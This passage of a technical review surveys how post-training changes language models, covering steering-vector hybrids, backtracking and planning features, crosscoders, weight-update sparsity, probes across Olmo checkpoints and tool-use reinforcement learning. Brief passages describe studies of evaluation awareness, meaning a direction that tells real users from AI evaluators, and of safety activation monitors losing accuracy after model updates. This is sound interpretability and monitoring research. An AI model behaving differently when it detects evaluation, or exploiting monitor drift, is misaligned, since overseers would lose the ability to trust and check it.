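| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 92.6, 94.8, 96.4 | 58% | 63.4, 84.4, 86.4 | 91% |

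The GSM8K percentages for the larger Qwen models mean little because the gaps are small. The 82%, for example, is 1.8 points of a 2.2-point gap. MATH500 is more informative, but even there the same unsteered Qwen2.5-32B scores 59.4 in one row and 63.4 in another.

Venhoff and colleagues took the 91% as strong evidence that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. Their checks on that pair support a weaker claim. With the bias vector alone, the hybrid scored 76.8, a gain of 13.4 points, compared with 21 for the full hybrid. It scored 77.8 when categories were chosen at random and 77.2 when random vectors replaced the category vectors. The hybrid therefore made about two thirds of the gain without the right vector at the right time. Only the remaining seven points or so fit the paper's title, which is about knowing when.

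The third step is also a problem because a strong model that picks among a weaker model's candidate tokens can guide the weaker model towards a right answer even if the steering vectors contain little information. None of the three checks removed this selection.

### A revision changes the conclusion

The 2026 revision uses a different method and adds four thinking models that the Open-Reasoner-Zero project trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues now look for tokens where the base model's first choice differs from what the thinking model wrote, and treat these as the places to steer. A small network sets the strength of each steering intervention. For each pair of models, they train three sets of vectors and use separate problems to choose one set before running the benchmarks.

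This version recovers about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning but only about 11% for distilled models, which learned by SFT. For QwQ-32B on MATH500, the share recovered is 14.3%, down from 91% in the 2025 version for the same pair of models. The revision also reclassifies QwQ as trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, although the 2025 version had used it as the main example of RLVR.

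The new split fits the finding of Yue and colleagues that distillation can extend the range of problems a model solves, while reinforcement learning mostly increases how often it produces solutions it could already reach. But the method may also suit some models better than others. The vectors are trained on reasoning cut off at 2,048 tokens, and distilled models often write much more than that, so the examples from those models may come mostly from the beginnings of long solutions. In the 14B distilled pair, 82% of the steering on MATH500 was for restating the problem, which is unlikely to be the hard part of solving it.

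Differences in prompting may also account for some of the gap. The base and hybrid models are given only the question, while the thinking models are also told to reason step by step. A better prompt might recover some of the same performance as steering, and more simply.

The hybrid solves one problem that the unsteered base model gets wrong. The task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and correctly answers 17. Reconsidering its first answer clearly helped, but the hybrid checks its values at only three points and never shows that nothing larger is possible.

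### A direction that only the trained model uses

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another. It used Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, one of the pairs in the table above, so the result concerns SFT, not reinforcement learning.

The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where the distilled model backtracked. The researchers ran both models over these texts and recorded their activations at layer 10 of 32. For each model, they averaged the activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions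 would score near 0.

Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as often as adding its own direction did. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. The base model's direction does not simply raise the probability of the word "wait", and it worked better than directions taken from other kinds of sentence. Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, but the increase was smaller.

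Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. The base model seems to represent something that precedes backtracking, perhaps doubt or an argument that isn't working, at least when processing text that another model wrote. However, the direction is active through much of the text, including where no backtracking follows, and backtracking also happens without it. The researchers call the direction one component of a mostly unknown mechanism. Measuring backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm" would also miss cases where a base model starts over without using either word.

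The study's findings differ from the first version of Venhoff and colleagues' paper, in which the base model can already carry out the behaviour and only needs to be steered at the right moment. In this study, the base model has a relevant signal, but steering with it has no effect. The low recovery for this pair on MATH500 fits better with Ward and colleagues' account, in which the distilled model learned a new use for information the base model already had.

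### Planning a word in advance

A model that writes one token at a time could still choose a later word and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When the model was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it had "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

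Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this into a general test and applied it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They say that a model is planning if one of its features meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding.** Converted directly into token scores, the feature ranks a word that comes later in the output among its top few.
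- **Precursor influence.** Suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the later word disappears from the output.

If suppressing the feature has an effect only just before the word, the model is improvising. Some cases remain undecided, such as when the later word already appears in the prompt or when suppression turns the output into nonsense. Testing every feature at every position would take more than 40 million tests for a 100-token prompt, so the researchers first narrow the search to features that help predict the next token, and suppress related features as a group.

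Given the couplet, the instruction-tuned Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria, and features for "habit" mattered only at the last word. Gemma and Claude both produced a rhyme, so the poems alone don't show that only one of them planned it.

For code, Nainani and colleagues took 60 simple Python problems that the instruction-tuned model solves. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvising. The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures were distributed at random among the 24 problems, all six would be on planned ones about 1% of the time.

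One problem is to find the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. When the instruction-tuned model opens the first bracket of the formula, features for the later "2" are already active. Suppressing them makes the model write a recursive program that fails. The base model has features for the "2" but also for a minus sign, and it writes a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features makes it write the right one. In this case, instruction tuning seems to have resolved a conflict between two plans that the base model already had.

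The paper concludes from such cases that tuning refines planning rather than creating it, but another of its examples fits less well. To build the largest number from a list of digits, the tuned model plans to sort them, while the base model plans to use the function "max" and shows no sign of planning to sort. The base model can plan in some sense, but the plan that works appears only after tuning.

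The method also makes the paper's conclusion easier to reach. The sparse autoencoders come from the base model, so they could miss a feature that exists only after tuning. The choice of problems guarantees the tuned model's perfect score, and the planned problems may be harder. A fairer comparison would include problems that only the base model solves.

Some of the detected plans are also doubtful. In the tetrahedral case, the earliest feature for the "2" appears in the model's first layer at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. Gemma processes text from left to right, so at that point it has probably not reached the words "tetrahedral number". This feature can hardly be a plan for that formula, and suppressing it may just disrupt how the model processes the instruction.

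### Planning words is different from planning actions

Unlike a model that plans to end a line with "rabbit", an agent does not control everything that happens before it reaches its goal. In the shop sales example, the agent could not know that the file had no "revenue" column until it ran its first program. To plan actions, an agent needs some expectation of what each action will do and a way to change the plan when the result is different.

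Gemma's plans are also shorter, covering a few tokens inside one program, whereas an agent may write thousands of tokens and call many tools between its first step and its goal. The agent can also write its plan down and reread it, so it doesn't need to hold the goal in its activations the whole time. Planning a few tokens ahead may still help an agent write a correct tool call, since the start of a command has to fit its end.

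Research on games comes closer to studying how models plan actions. Nainani and colleagues mention a chess network that shows signs of encoding moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns, and a program for the puzzle game Sokoban that encodes the box moves it will make. In both games, each move affects which later moves are possible. But these are specialised networks, and the games have fixed rules. To run a comparable test on a language agent, researchers could find a feature for a later tool call, suppress it several steps before the call and see whether the agent takes a different route. They could then change what a tool returns and see whether the feature changes too.

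### One dictionary for several checkpoints

All these studies begin with a behaviour that the researchers already had in mind. A crosscoder is a way to look for differences without choosing one first. It works like a sparse autoencoder but learns from two models at once. As *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains, each feature has a pair of directions, one in the base model and one in the chat model. Both models' activations on a text $x$ are rebuilt from the same feature strengths:

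$$a^{m}(x) \approx b^{m} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{m}$$

Here $a^{m}(x)$ is the activation in model $m$, $b^{m}$ is a constant, $f_j(x)$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active, and $d_j^{m}$ is its direction in that model. If a feature's direction has zero length in the base model, training appears to have created the feature.

The paper identifies two ways a crosscoder can make a shared feature look new to the chat model. In one, complete shrinkage, the sparsity penalty can push a feature's base-model direction to zero even if the base model uses the feature. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the crosscoder minimises squared error plus 0.4 times the length of each direction. The best length is then the true strength minus 0.2, or zero if that would be negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.8 and the base direction gets 0, so a feature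 that is weak in the base model looks new in the chat model.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in the two models. It might use a single "checking arithmetic" feature in the chat model but combine a "checking" feature with an "arithmetic" feature in the base model. The penalty is the same either way, so the single feature may look chat-only even though both models represent the concept.

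Newer methods reduce some of these problems but still need checking. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) keeps a limited number of the strongest features instead of penalising their size. It compares models as different as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and tests whether steering with the features it finds affects behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding a feature that passes a steering test in all ten models with narrow fine-tuning, while three versions of an older approach failed on between four and six. It calls these failures false positives, though most people would call them misses. A method with no false positives by this definition could still report many false differences alongside the real one.

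These papers compare two models at a time. The formula would extend easily to a lineage, with one direction per checkpoint for each feature, and the lengths of those directions would show when the feature appears. On Olmo 3, a crosscoder could cover the base model and the SFT, DPO and final Think models. Complete shrinkage would be an even bigger problem there, because a feature that grows gradually could seem to appear suddenly at the stage where it became strong enough to survive the penalty. Two step checkpoints from almost the same point in training would be a useful control. If the crosscoder finds many features in only one of them, its other findings deserve little trust.

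### Subtracting the weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of public checkpoints before and after fine-tuning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

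The changes were spread across nearly all layers. When the researchers repeated one training run but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. They suggest that reinforcement learning changes so few weights because the model learns from text close to what it would already write. As evidence, SFT on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged.

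Later work found that rounding explains much of the effect. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that a change disappears if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. A typical reinforcement learning step moves it by about 0.000003, so it would need roughly 26 steps in the same direction. In the paper's runs, training computed a change for about 99% of the weights at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small changes add up, and some eventually become large enough to change the bfloat16 value. SFT typically uses higher learning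 rates, so more of its changes survive rounding.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the subtraction with a test adapted to bfloat16. A fixed threshold can overlook real changes in very small weights. These are some of their results:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO on mathematics | 68.3% |
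| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The 8B model after that SFT | GRPO on mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, on a wide mix of tasks | 38.4% |

Reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does, but most weights changed in the ProRL run. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate.

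They argue that rounding can't explain where the changes occur. Five reinforcement learning runs from the same 1.5B model used different data and methods, yet changed many of the same weights. In one layer, of the weights that at least one of two runs changed, about 58% were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The pattern was already visible at step 240 of a run and persisted at steps 720 and 1,200. The researchers attribute it to the structure of the pretrained weights. The overlap disappeared when they rotated some of the weights without changing the model's outputs.

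The weights that change may still not be special. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a random 1% of a model's weights can match full RLVR, so Mukherjee and colleagues' success with their chosen subset is weaker evidence than it first appeared that the subset is special.

Step checkpoints also show that the share of changed weights keeps rising during training. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs, it rose gradually towards 20%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) tracked reinforcement learning checkpoints of models with one and four billion weights and found the same trend, while accuracy moved up and down. The share of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned. Even 20% of an 8B model is 1.6 billion weights, which is plenty for learning something new.

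### Does training reuse what exists?

Post-training almost always builds on what the base model can already do, in a loose sense, because it starts from the base model's weights and changes them in small steps. Saying so is informative only if it rules something out, such as the trained model having a skill that the base model could not be made to use. The revised results of Venhoff and colleagues suggest that some RL-trained models have few such skills on these mathematics tests. For distilled models, the evidence either suggests that they have more of them or is inconclusive.

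Steering can also add ability, so "no weight updates" doesn't mean that nothing was learned. The vectors are trained on the thinking model's text. For a 32B Qwen model, the small network that sets their strength has about 2.6 million trainable parameters. That is far fewer than the model's 32 billion, but *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* shows that training a small part of a model can be enough to match RLVR.

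As a control, a researcher could train the same kind of vectors on checkpoints from early in pretraining, just before mid-training and the end of base training. If steering helps all three equally, it probably supplies much of the skill itself. If steering works only after mid-training, the model probably acquired the skill during that stage. Venhoff and colleagues write that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pretraining, but testing only a finished base model can't distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of mid-training. The distinction matters for Olmo 3 because its mid-training data includes thinking traces.

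Even a perfect steering result on the base and final checkpoints would show only that the base model can be made to backtrack. Reinforcement learning may produce backtracking through a different mechanism. To find out, a researcher could follow the base model's backtracking direction through the step checkpoints of an RL-Zero run and see whether it begins to trigger backtracking before, during or after the rise in accuracy. A stronger test would rerun the training while removing that direction from the activations at every step. If the model still learned to backtrack just as quickly, that would show training did not need the direction.

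## What a model represents and what it outputs across checkpoints

In a September 2026 preprint, Ravulapalli and Chadha cite a summary of 11,583 attempts by coding agents to repair software. In 27% of the failed attempts, the agent opened a file that needed editing but never edited it. The model may have represented what it had to do without acting on it. To study that kind of failure under controlled conditions, they tested public checkpoints from pretraining and post-training on a much simpler task. They don't show that errors on the simple task have the same cause as the missing edits, and the records behind the 27% are not public.

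### Remembering which task belongs to what

Each trial lists $K$ pairs of a noun and an action word, adds a block of distracting text, and ends with a prompt for one noun's action. A made-up trial with four pairs could read "river: paint, clock: sell, horse: fold, window: count", followed by dozens of random tokens and "The task for horse is:". The model is right if it scores "fold" above every other word in a pool of 25 actions. Researchers call the link between a noun and its action a binding. The pairs are new in every trial, so the model can't answer from facts it learned in training.

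Ravulapalli and Chadha train a probe to name the right action from the model's activations at the last token of the question. The probe has to beat a baseline of $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of noun-action pairs in the prompt. This is 12.5% with eight pairs and 16.7% with six. A probe could reach that accuracy by detecting which actions appear in the prompt and picking one, without detecting which noun each belongs to. Random guessing from the pool would succeed 4% of the time.

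On the trials a model gets wrong, a probe could score above $1/K$ simply by favouring early pairs, if most of those errors involve pairs near the start of the list. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, ruled this out by keeping a list of eight pairs fixed and asking about each noun in turn. In 15 of 16 models, the probe's answer followed the noun in the question more often than the baseline rate. On the models' errors, the probes named the right action about 32% of the time on average, against a baseline of 12.5%.

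### A probe can be right without the output losing anything

A language model's last step turns its activations into a score for each possible token. When a probe reads the right action from the activations but the model answers wrongly, this step hasn't necessarily discarded the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with an example that has two possible answers.

Suppose A and B are each right half the time, and the activations record which one is right. The last step always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right.

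| Right answer | Score for A | Score for B | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | A | A |
| B | 0 | −1 | A | B |

The model always answers A, so it is wrong whenever B is right, and the probe gets all of those cases right. But the scores contain the same information as the activations, because B's score alone is enough to determine the right answer. Adding 1.5 to B's score would make the model right every time.

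The same point holds in general. Let $Z$ be the right answer, $R$ the activations just before the last step, $S$ the scores and $\hat{Z}$ the answer with the highest score. Then

$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the right answer. The model computes the scores from the activations and the answer from the scores, so this uncertainty can grow or stay the same but never shrink. Any information lost in the last step would appear as a gap between the first two terms. Comparing a probe with the model's answer spans all three, so the gap it finds may come entirely from picking the top score. The comparison is also lopsided on errors, where the model's accuracy is zero by definition.

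A fairer test is to train a second probe on the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B and found no detectable difference between the two probes on the final checkpoint's errors. The probe on the activations was right 14.0% of the time and the probe on the scores 18.1%. Both figures are close to the 16.7% baseline for six pairs, so little of what the probes learned carried over to the test's new prompt wording. The comparison could therefore easily have missed a real difference. On another task, tracking a variable through a Python program, probes did far better than the baseline on the errors of six models but never beat the models' own scores.

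### From pretraining through RLVR

During pretraining, the binding became easier to decode in Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, but not in two smaller ones. Ravulapalli and Chadha also steered the models: whenever the probe disagreed with the model's answer, they pushed the activations away from that answer and towards the probe's. In Pythia-1.4B, this repaired 1.9% of errors early in pretraining and 66.8% late. Steering can also make right answers wrong, but it raised the final checkpoint's accuracy over all trials from 32.3% to 75.3%. At step 8,000, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%. Much of the rise in the repair rate probably came from the probe becoming more accurate. At step 8,000, steering towards the true answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, compared with 56 when the probe chose the target. The two methods are identical when the probe is right, so the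 probe must have been wrong on at least 183 of those errors.

For post-training, they tested the four stage endpoints of OLMo 2 7B:

| Checkpoint | Recall failures in 400 trials | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 194 | 0.787 |
| SFT | 58 | 0.953 |
| DPO | 49 | Little further change |
| Instruct, after RLVR | 48 | Little further change |

Nearly all of the improvement came with SFT. The later drop from 58 failures to 49 could be due to chance, given 400 trials. SFT also raised the correlation between the probe's and the model's rankings of the candidate actions from 0.367 to 0.667.

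The base model already represented many bindings that it failed to report. If the two columns cover the same trials, the probe was right on at least 109 of the base model's 194 errors. SFT did more than teach the model how to give its answer, because the probe's accuracy also improved and the probe doesn't depend on the answer. The bindings must have become easier for a simple probe to read, though the endpoints alone can't show why. The public release lacked the raw data for these results and the script that summarises them, so outsiders can't yet recompute the table.

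### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can use probes to follow a representation through training in two ways. They can train a probe on one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others (a frozen probe), or train a new probe on each checkpoint (a refitted probe).

When a frozen probe becomes less accurate, the model may have lost the information or started to encode it in a different direction. The probe also can't detect anything that the model begins to represent in a new way. A refitted probe can find the new direction, so its accuracy may stay level even when the representation changes a great deal. Because it is trained on labelled examples from every checkpoint, it may also learn to use weak traces that the model itself doesn't use. Neither kind of probe shows that the model uses the information the probe detects.

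Ravulapalli and Chadha used both on the Olmo 3 RL-Zero code model. Over 2,400 steps of GRPO, the model's recall with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510. That is 24 fewer right answers in 300 trials, or about two standard errors, so the drop is probably real. The training rewarded only code, so worse recall of arbitrary word pairs doesn't necessarily mean the model became worse at programming.

In one passage, the paper reports no detected trend for the refitted probe over this run, but in another it reports a fall from 0.864 to 0.792 (p = 0.012). The two analyses must have used different sets of checkpoints, because the first used five and the second gives a p-value of 0.0004 for the frozen probe, which is impossible with fewer than seven. The binding clearly remained decodable throughout, but the paper doesn't settle whether it became slightly less so. Even the finding of no trend doesn't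 show that the information stayed constant, because it is based on so few checkpoints.

The score of the frozen probe, which was trained on the base model, fell further, from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting recovered about half of this drop, so that half must come from the frozen probe being out of date. The other half could be lost information, or information that a linear probe can no longer decode.

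Other kinds of training can make a frozen probe less accurate even when the model loses hardly any of the information the probe detects. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes to detect things such as harmful requests and personal data, then updated the models. Duan measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Storing the weights less precisely lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, did so in 43%. In a check of 42 cases, retraining the probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC.

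Duan also repaired frozen probes without any labels. The method runs the same prompts through the old and new models and learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones. It recovered at least half of the lost performance in all 111 cases that needed repair. Running it on the RL-Zero code checkpoints would be an easy next step. If the map brought the frozen probe up to the refitted probe's accuracy, most of the gap between the two would come from a simple shift in the activations.

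Comparing probe directions is a more direct check. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a direction in each of the Olmo 3 base, SFT, DPO and final Think models that separates prompts announcing a real user from prompts announcing an AI evaluator. The directions from the three post-trained checkpoints were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. A probe of this kind trained after SFT should therefore still work after RLVR, while one trained on the base model needs checking. The RL-Zero run started from a base model, which may be one reason its frozen probe lost accuracy so quickly, but the two studies also probed for different information.

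### When answers improve but the probe does not

OLMo 2 became better at recalling bindings as its probe improved, but a model's answers can also improve while a refitted probe's performance stays about the same. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo 2 1B through 13 RLVR checkpoints, from step 200 to step 2,600. They planted mistakes, such as adding 3 to a number, in the model's solutions to school mathematics problems and trained probes to detect the effects on a later step. The probes' AUROC for mistakes that added 3 stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, with no clear trend, while the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

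They conclude that RLVR changes the model's answers but not its representation of reasoning errors. To check that their method could detect change, they trained a probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but was near chance at the reasoning steps.

The result covers less of training than the paper's title suggests. The first checkpoint had already been through SFT, DPO and 200 steps of RLVR, so the result can't show any earlier changes. The gain in accuracy was also small. Coverage with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128. The probes' performance also depended heavily on the amount of data. In a follow-up with about a fifth more solutions of one type, AUROC was roughly 0.1 higher.

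Bangera and Gupta add that error detectors trained on the base model should work throughout RLVR, but they tested neither a base model nor a frozen probe. They could not tell early and late checkpoints apart at the reasoning steps, so a detector trained at step 200 would plausibly still work at step 2,600. The 0.72 and 0.83 similarities in Olmo 3 are a reason to doubt that a detector trained before SFT would also keep working at later checkpoints.

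If the representation hardly changes, post-training may instead improve the written reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tests this with addition problems on the Olmo 3 7B Instruct branch. In long addition, each column may carry a 1 to the next, so the researcher knows exactly what intermediate information the model needs. Probes read the carries about equally well after SFT and after RLVR. Dalton did not probe the DPO checkpoint.

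Dalton then gave each checkpoint's written reasoning to the other two and asked them for the final answer. All three checkpoints were more accurate with reasoning from the final model than with reasoning from the SFT or DPO model. They did about equally well when given the same reasoning, so the final model's advantage lay mostly in the reasoning it wrote. Some of that advantage could be trivial, because the receiving model may copy an answer that the reasoning already contains.

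Another test blocked the final model's attention to a statement about a carry and the statement just before it. This changed the relevant digit more often than blocking a random pair of statements did. Blocking the carry statement alone had little extra effect, probably because the model could recover the carry from the statement before it. The final model therefore partly depended on its written carries, although blocking them also disturbed other digits.

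Changing the carries in the activations was much harder than reading them. Dalton tried to swap a carry between matched problems to change one digit of the answer and leave the rest the same. A learned swap succeeded in one of 64 cases for the SFT model and eight of 64 for the final model. Copying activations directly from one problem to the other never worked. The probe may have read a by-product of the calculation, or the model may store carries in a form that these methods can't edit. Steering worked much better on bindings, so success in controlling one kind of decodable information is weak evidence that another can be controlled.

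### Plans, goals and choice of tool

An agent has to keep track of facts that change as it works, which is harder than remembering a list. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried a task in which the contents of several boxes change during the prompt. Their probe decoded the original contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, depending on the model, but the current contents with at most 0.29. A similar probe on an agent might detect the agent's original plan but not its current one.

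Studies of agents' plans and goals have mostly used finished models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved around a grid. Probes could decode the positions of the agent and its goal from the model's activations. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the activations also held information about a longer plan, but afterwards that information was more narrowly about the next move. The study can't show when this pattern emerged in training because it didn't include earlier checkpoints, and the planning test by Nainani and colleagues covered only two endpoints.

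*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares endpoints, in this case base and instruction-tuned models, for tool choice. It averages a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool, then matches new requests to the nearest average. This method identified the right tool in Gemma and Llama base models that were poor at writing the call themselves. At middle layers, averages from a base model kept most of their accuracy when applied unchanged to its instruction-tuned version.

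A separate program that turns sentences into vectors identified the right tool about as well from the request alone, so that result doesn't show that the base models had chosen a tool. A request about rain in Tokyo is about the weather whether or not the model will call a weather tool. The evidence for a real choice is stronger in the instruction-tuned models. Steering from one tool's average towards another's switched the call to the second tool in 56% to 78% of pairs across eight models.

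An agent must also decide whether to call a tool at all. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this in seven finished models by changing one verb in a request, such as "write" to "discuss". In Qwen3-8B, the difference in activations between the two versions gave a direction that controlled the decision. Adding it during long customer-support tasks produced a tool call on 70.0% of turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. The tendency to call a tool came mainly from the part of the prompt that shows the format of a call, and verbs such as "discuss" suppressed it.

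Researchers could use Olmo 3 to find when each signal emerges, because its training first includes function-calling data in Instruct SFT. They could run both methods on the Think SFT checkpoint and the three Instruct checkpoints. If the direction that controls calling first works in the Instruct SFT checkpoint, they could use the step checkpoints from that stage to check whether it develops before or after the model begins to write valid calls.

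Studying the missing edits requires a different experiment, on an agent that has opened the right file and is about to move on. A probe would have to show that the model represents the need for a change at that point, and outperform a probe trained on the model's output scores. If steering towards that representation then made the agent edit the file correctly, that would give some support to the comparison with bindings.

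## How tool use changes during reinforcement learning

Gong and colleagues could raise or lower the rate of tool calls in finished models by steering. Reinforcement learning also changes that rate, but a higher rate isn't always better. A model may call a tool more often because it has learned what the tool is good for, or only because training rewards calls. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to solve problems with a code interpreter and tracked both the number of calls and the share that worked. Their best model, DemyAgent-4B, has four billion weights.

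### Five parts of tool use

With a series of checkpoints, a researcher could track five parts of tool use separately:

| Part | What to measure at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Well-formed calls | Share of attempted calls that follow the required format exactly, judged from the model's raw output |
| Calls made when needed | Call rate on problems the checkpoint can't solve without the tool, compared with its call rate on problems it can |
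| Correct arguments | Share of calls that ask for the right thing, such as a program that computes the quantity the problem needs |
| Use of the result | How often the answer changes when the researcher alters what the tool returns |
| Gain from the tool | Score with the tool minus the same checkpoint's score without it |

As a model gets better at working through arithmetic in text, its later checkpoints need the interpreter for fewer problems, so a falling call rate can be a sign of progress. The researcher therefore has to test every checkpoint both with and without the interpreter.

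Here is an invented example with 100 problems and two checkpoints from the same reinforcement learning run:

| | Step 0 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the model calls the tool | 20 | 95 |
| Solved both with and without the tool | 42 | 58 |
| Solved only with the tool | 8 | 8 |
| Solved only without the tool | 2 | 4 |
| Total solved with the tool | 50 | 66 |
| Total solved without the tool | 44 | 62 |

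The score rose by 18 points without the tool and by 16 points with it, so the rise with the tool doesn't show that the model learned to use the interpreter. A reader who saw a chart of only the call rate and the score with the tool would probably conclude that it had, because both rose. At each checkpoint, the model solves eight problems with the interpreter that it fails without it. Most of the extra calls at step 400 could be programs that check an answer the model already had. The net gain from the tool fell from six problems to four, but a real test of this size couldn't distinguish that from no change.

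### Real and stitched training examples

Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which Alibaba had already post-trained. Before reinforcement learning, they compared two sets of SFT examples. One came from ReTool, an earlier project that replaced some of the hard steps in long written solutions with tool calls and their results. Yu and colleagues call these trajectories "stitched". For the other set, they had a 30B coding model solve problems with a working interpreter and kept 3,000 of its complete trajectories.

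These are the results on AIME 2025 with the interpreter available, in percent. The average is over 32 attempts per problem.

| SFT data | 7B, average | 7B, pass@32 | 4B, average | 4B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | Not reported | 16.3 | Not reported |
| Stitched | 5.2 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 22.2 |
| Real | 18.2 | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.9 |

SFT on the stitched examples made the 4B model much worse than it was without SFT. Yu and colleagues explain that real trajectories include the analysis before a call, checks of its result, and recovery from failed programs. A stitched trajectory replaces a written step with a call, with little to show why a call was better there.

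That explanation is plausible, but the two sets also differ in other ways. Only a third of the real trajectories use ReTool's problems. Another third use LeetCode programming puzzles, and the rest come from a general reasoning set. The researchers also used a grading model to pick the best of the LeetCode and ReTool trajectories. To isolate the effect of stitching, they would need both kinds of trajectory for the same problems, from the same teacher and filtered the same way.

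### DemyAgent-4B with and without tools

Yu and colleagues then trained the 4B model with GRPO on about 30,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming. GPQA-Diamond, one of their tests, contains graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Original model, no tools | Original model, with tools | DemyAgent-4B, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 17.9 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 47.4 | 16.3 | 70.0 |
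| GPQA-Diamond | 52.0 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 35.1 | 23.0 | 26.8 |

When both models use tools, DemyAgent-4B scores 53.7 points higher than the original model on AIME 2025. Much of that gain only makes up for a loss, because the original model scored 31.1 points lower with tools than without them. Compared with the original model without tools, DemyAgent-4B scores 22.6 points higher on AIME 2025, 9.3 higher on AIME 2024 and 6.5 higher on GPQA-Diamond. It scores 8.3 points lower on LiveCodeBench, although its training included programming problems. The comparison with the original model without tools is rougher than the others because Yu and colleagues did not run that model without tools on LiveCodeBench or AIME 2025 themselves.

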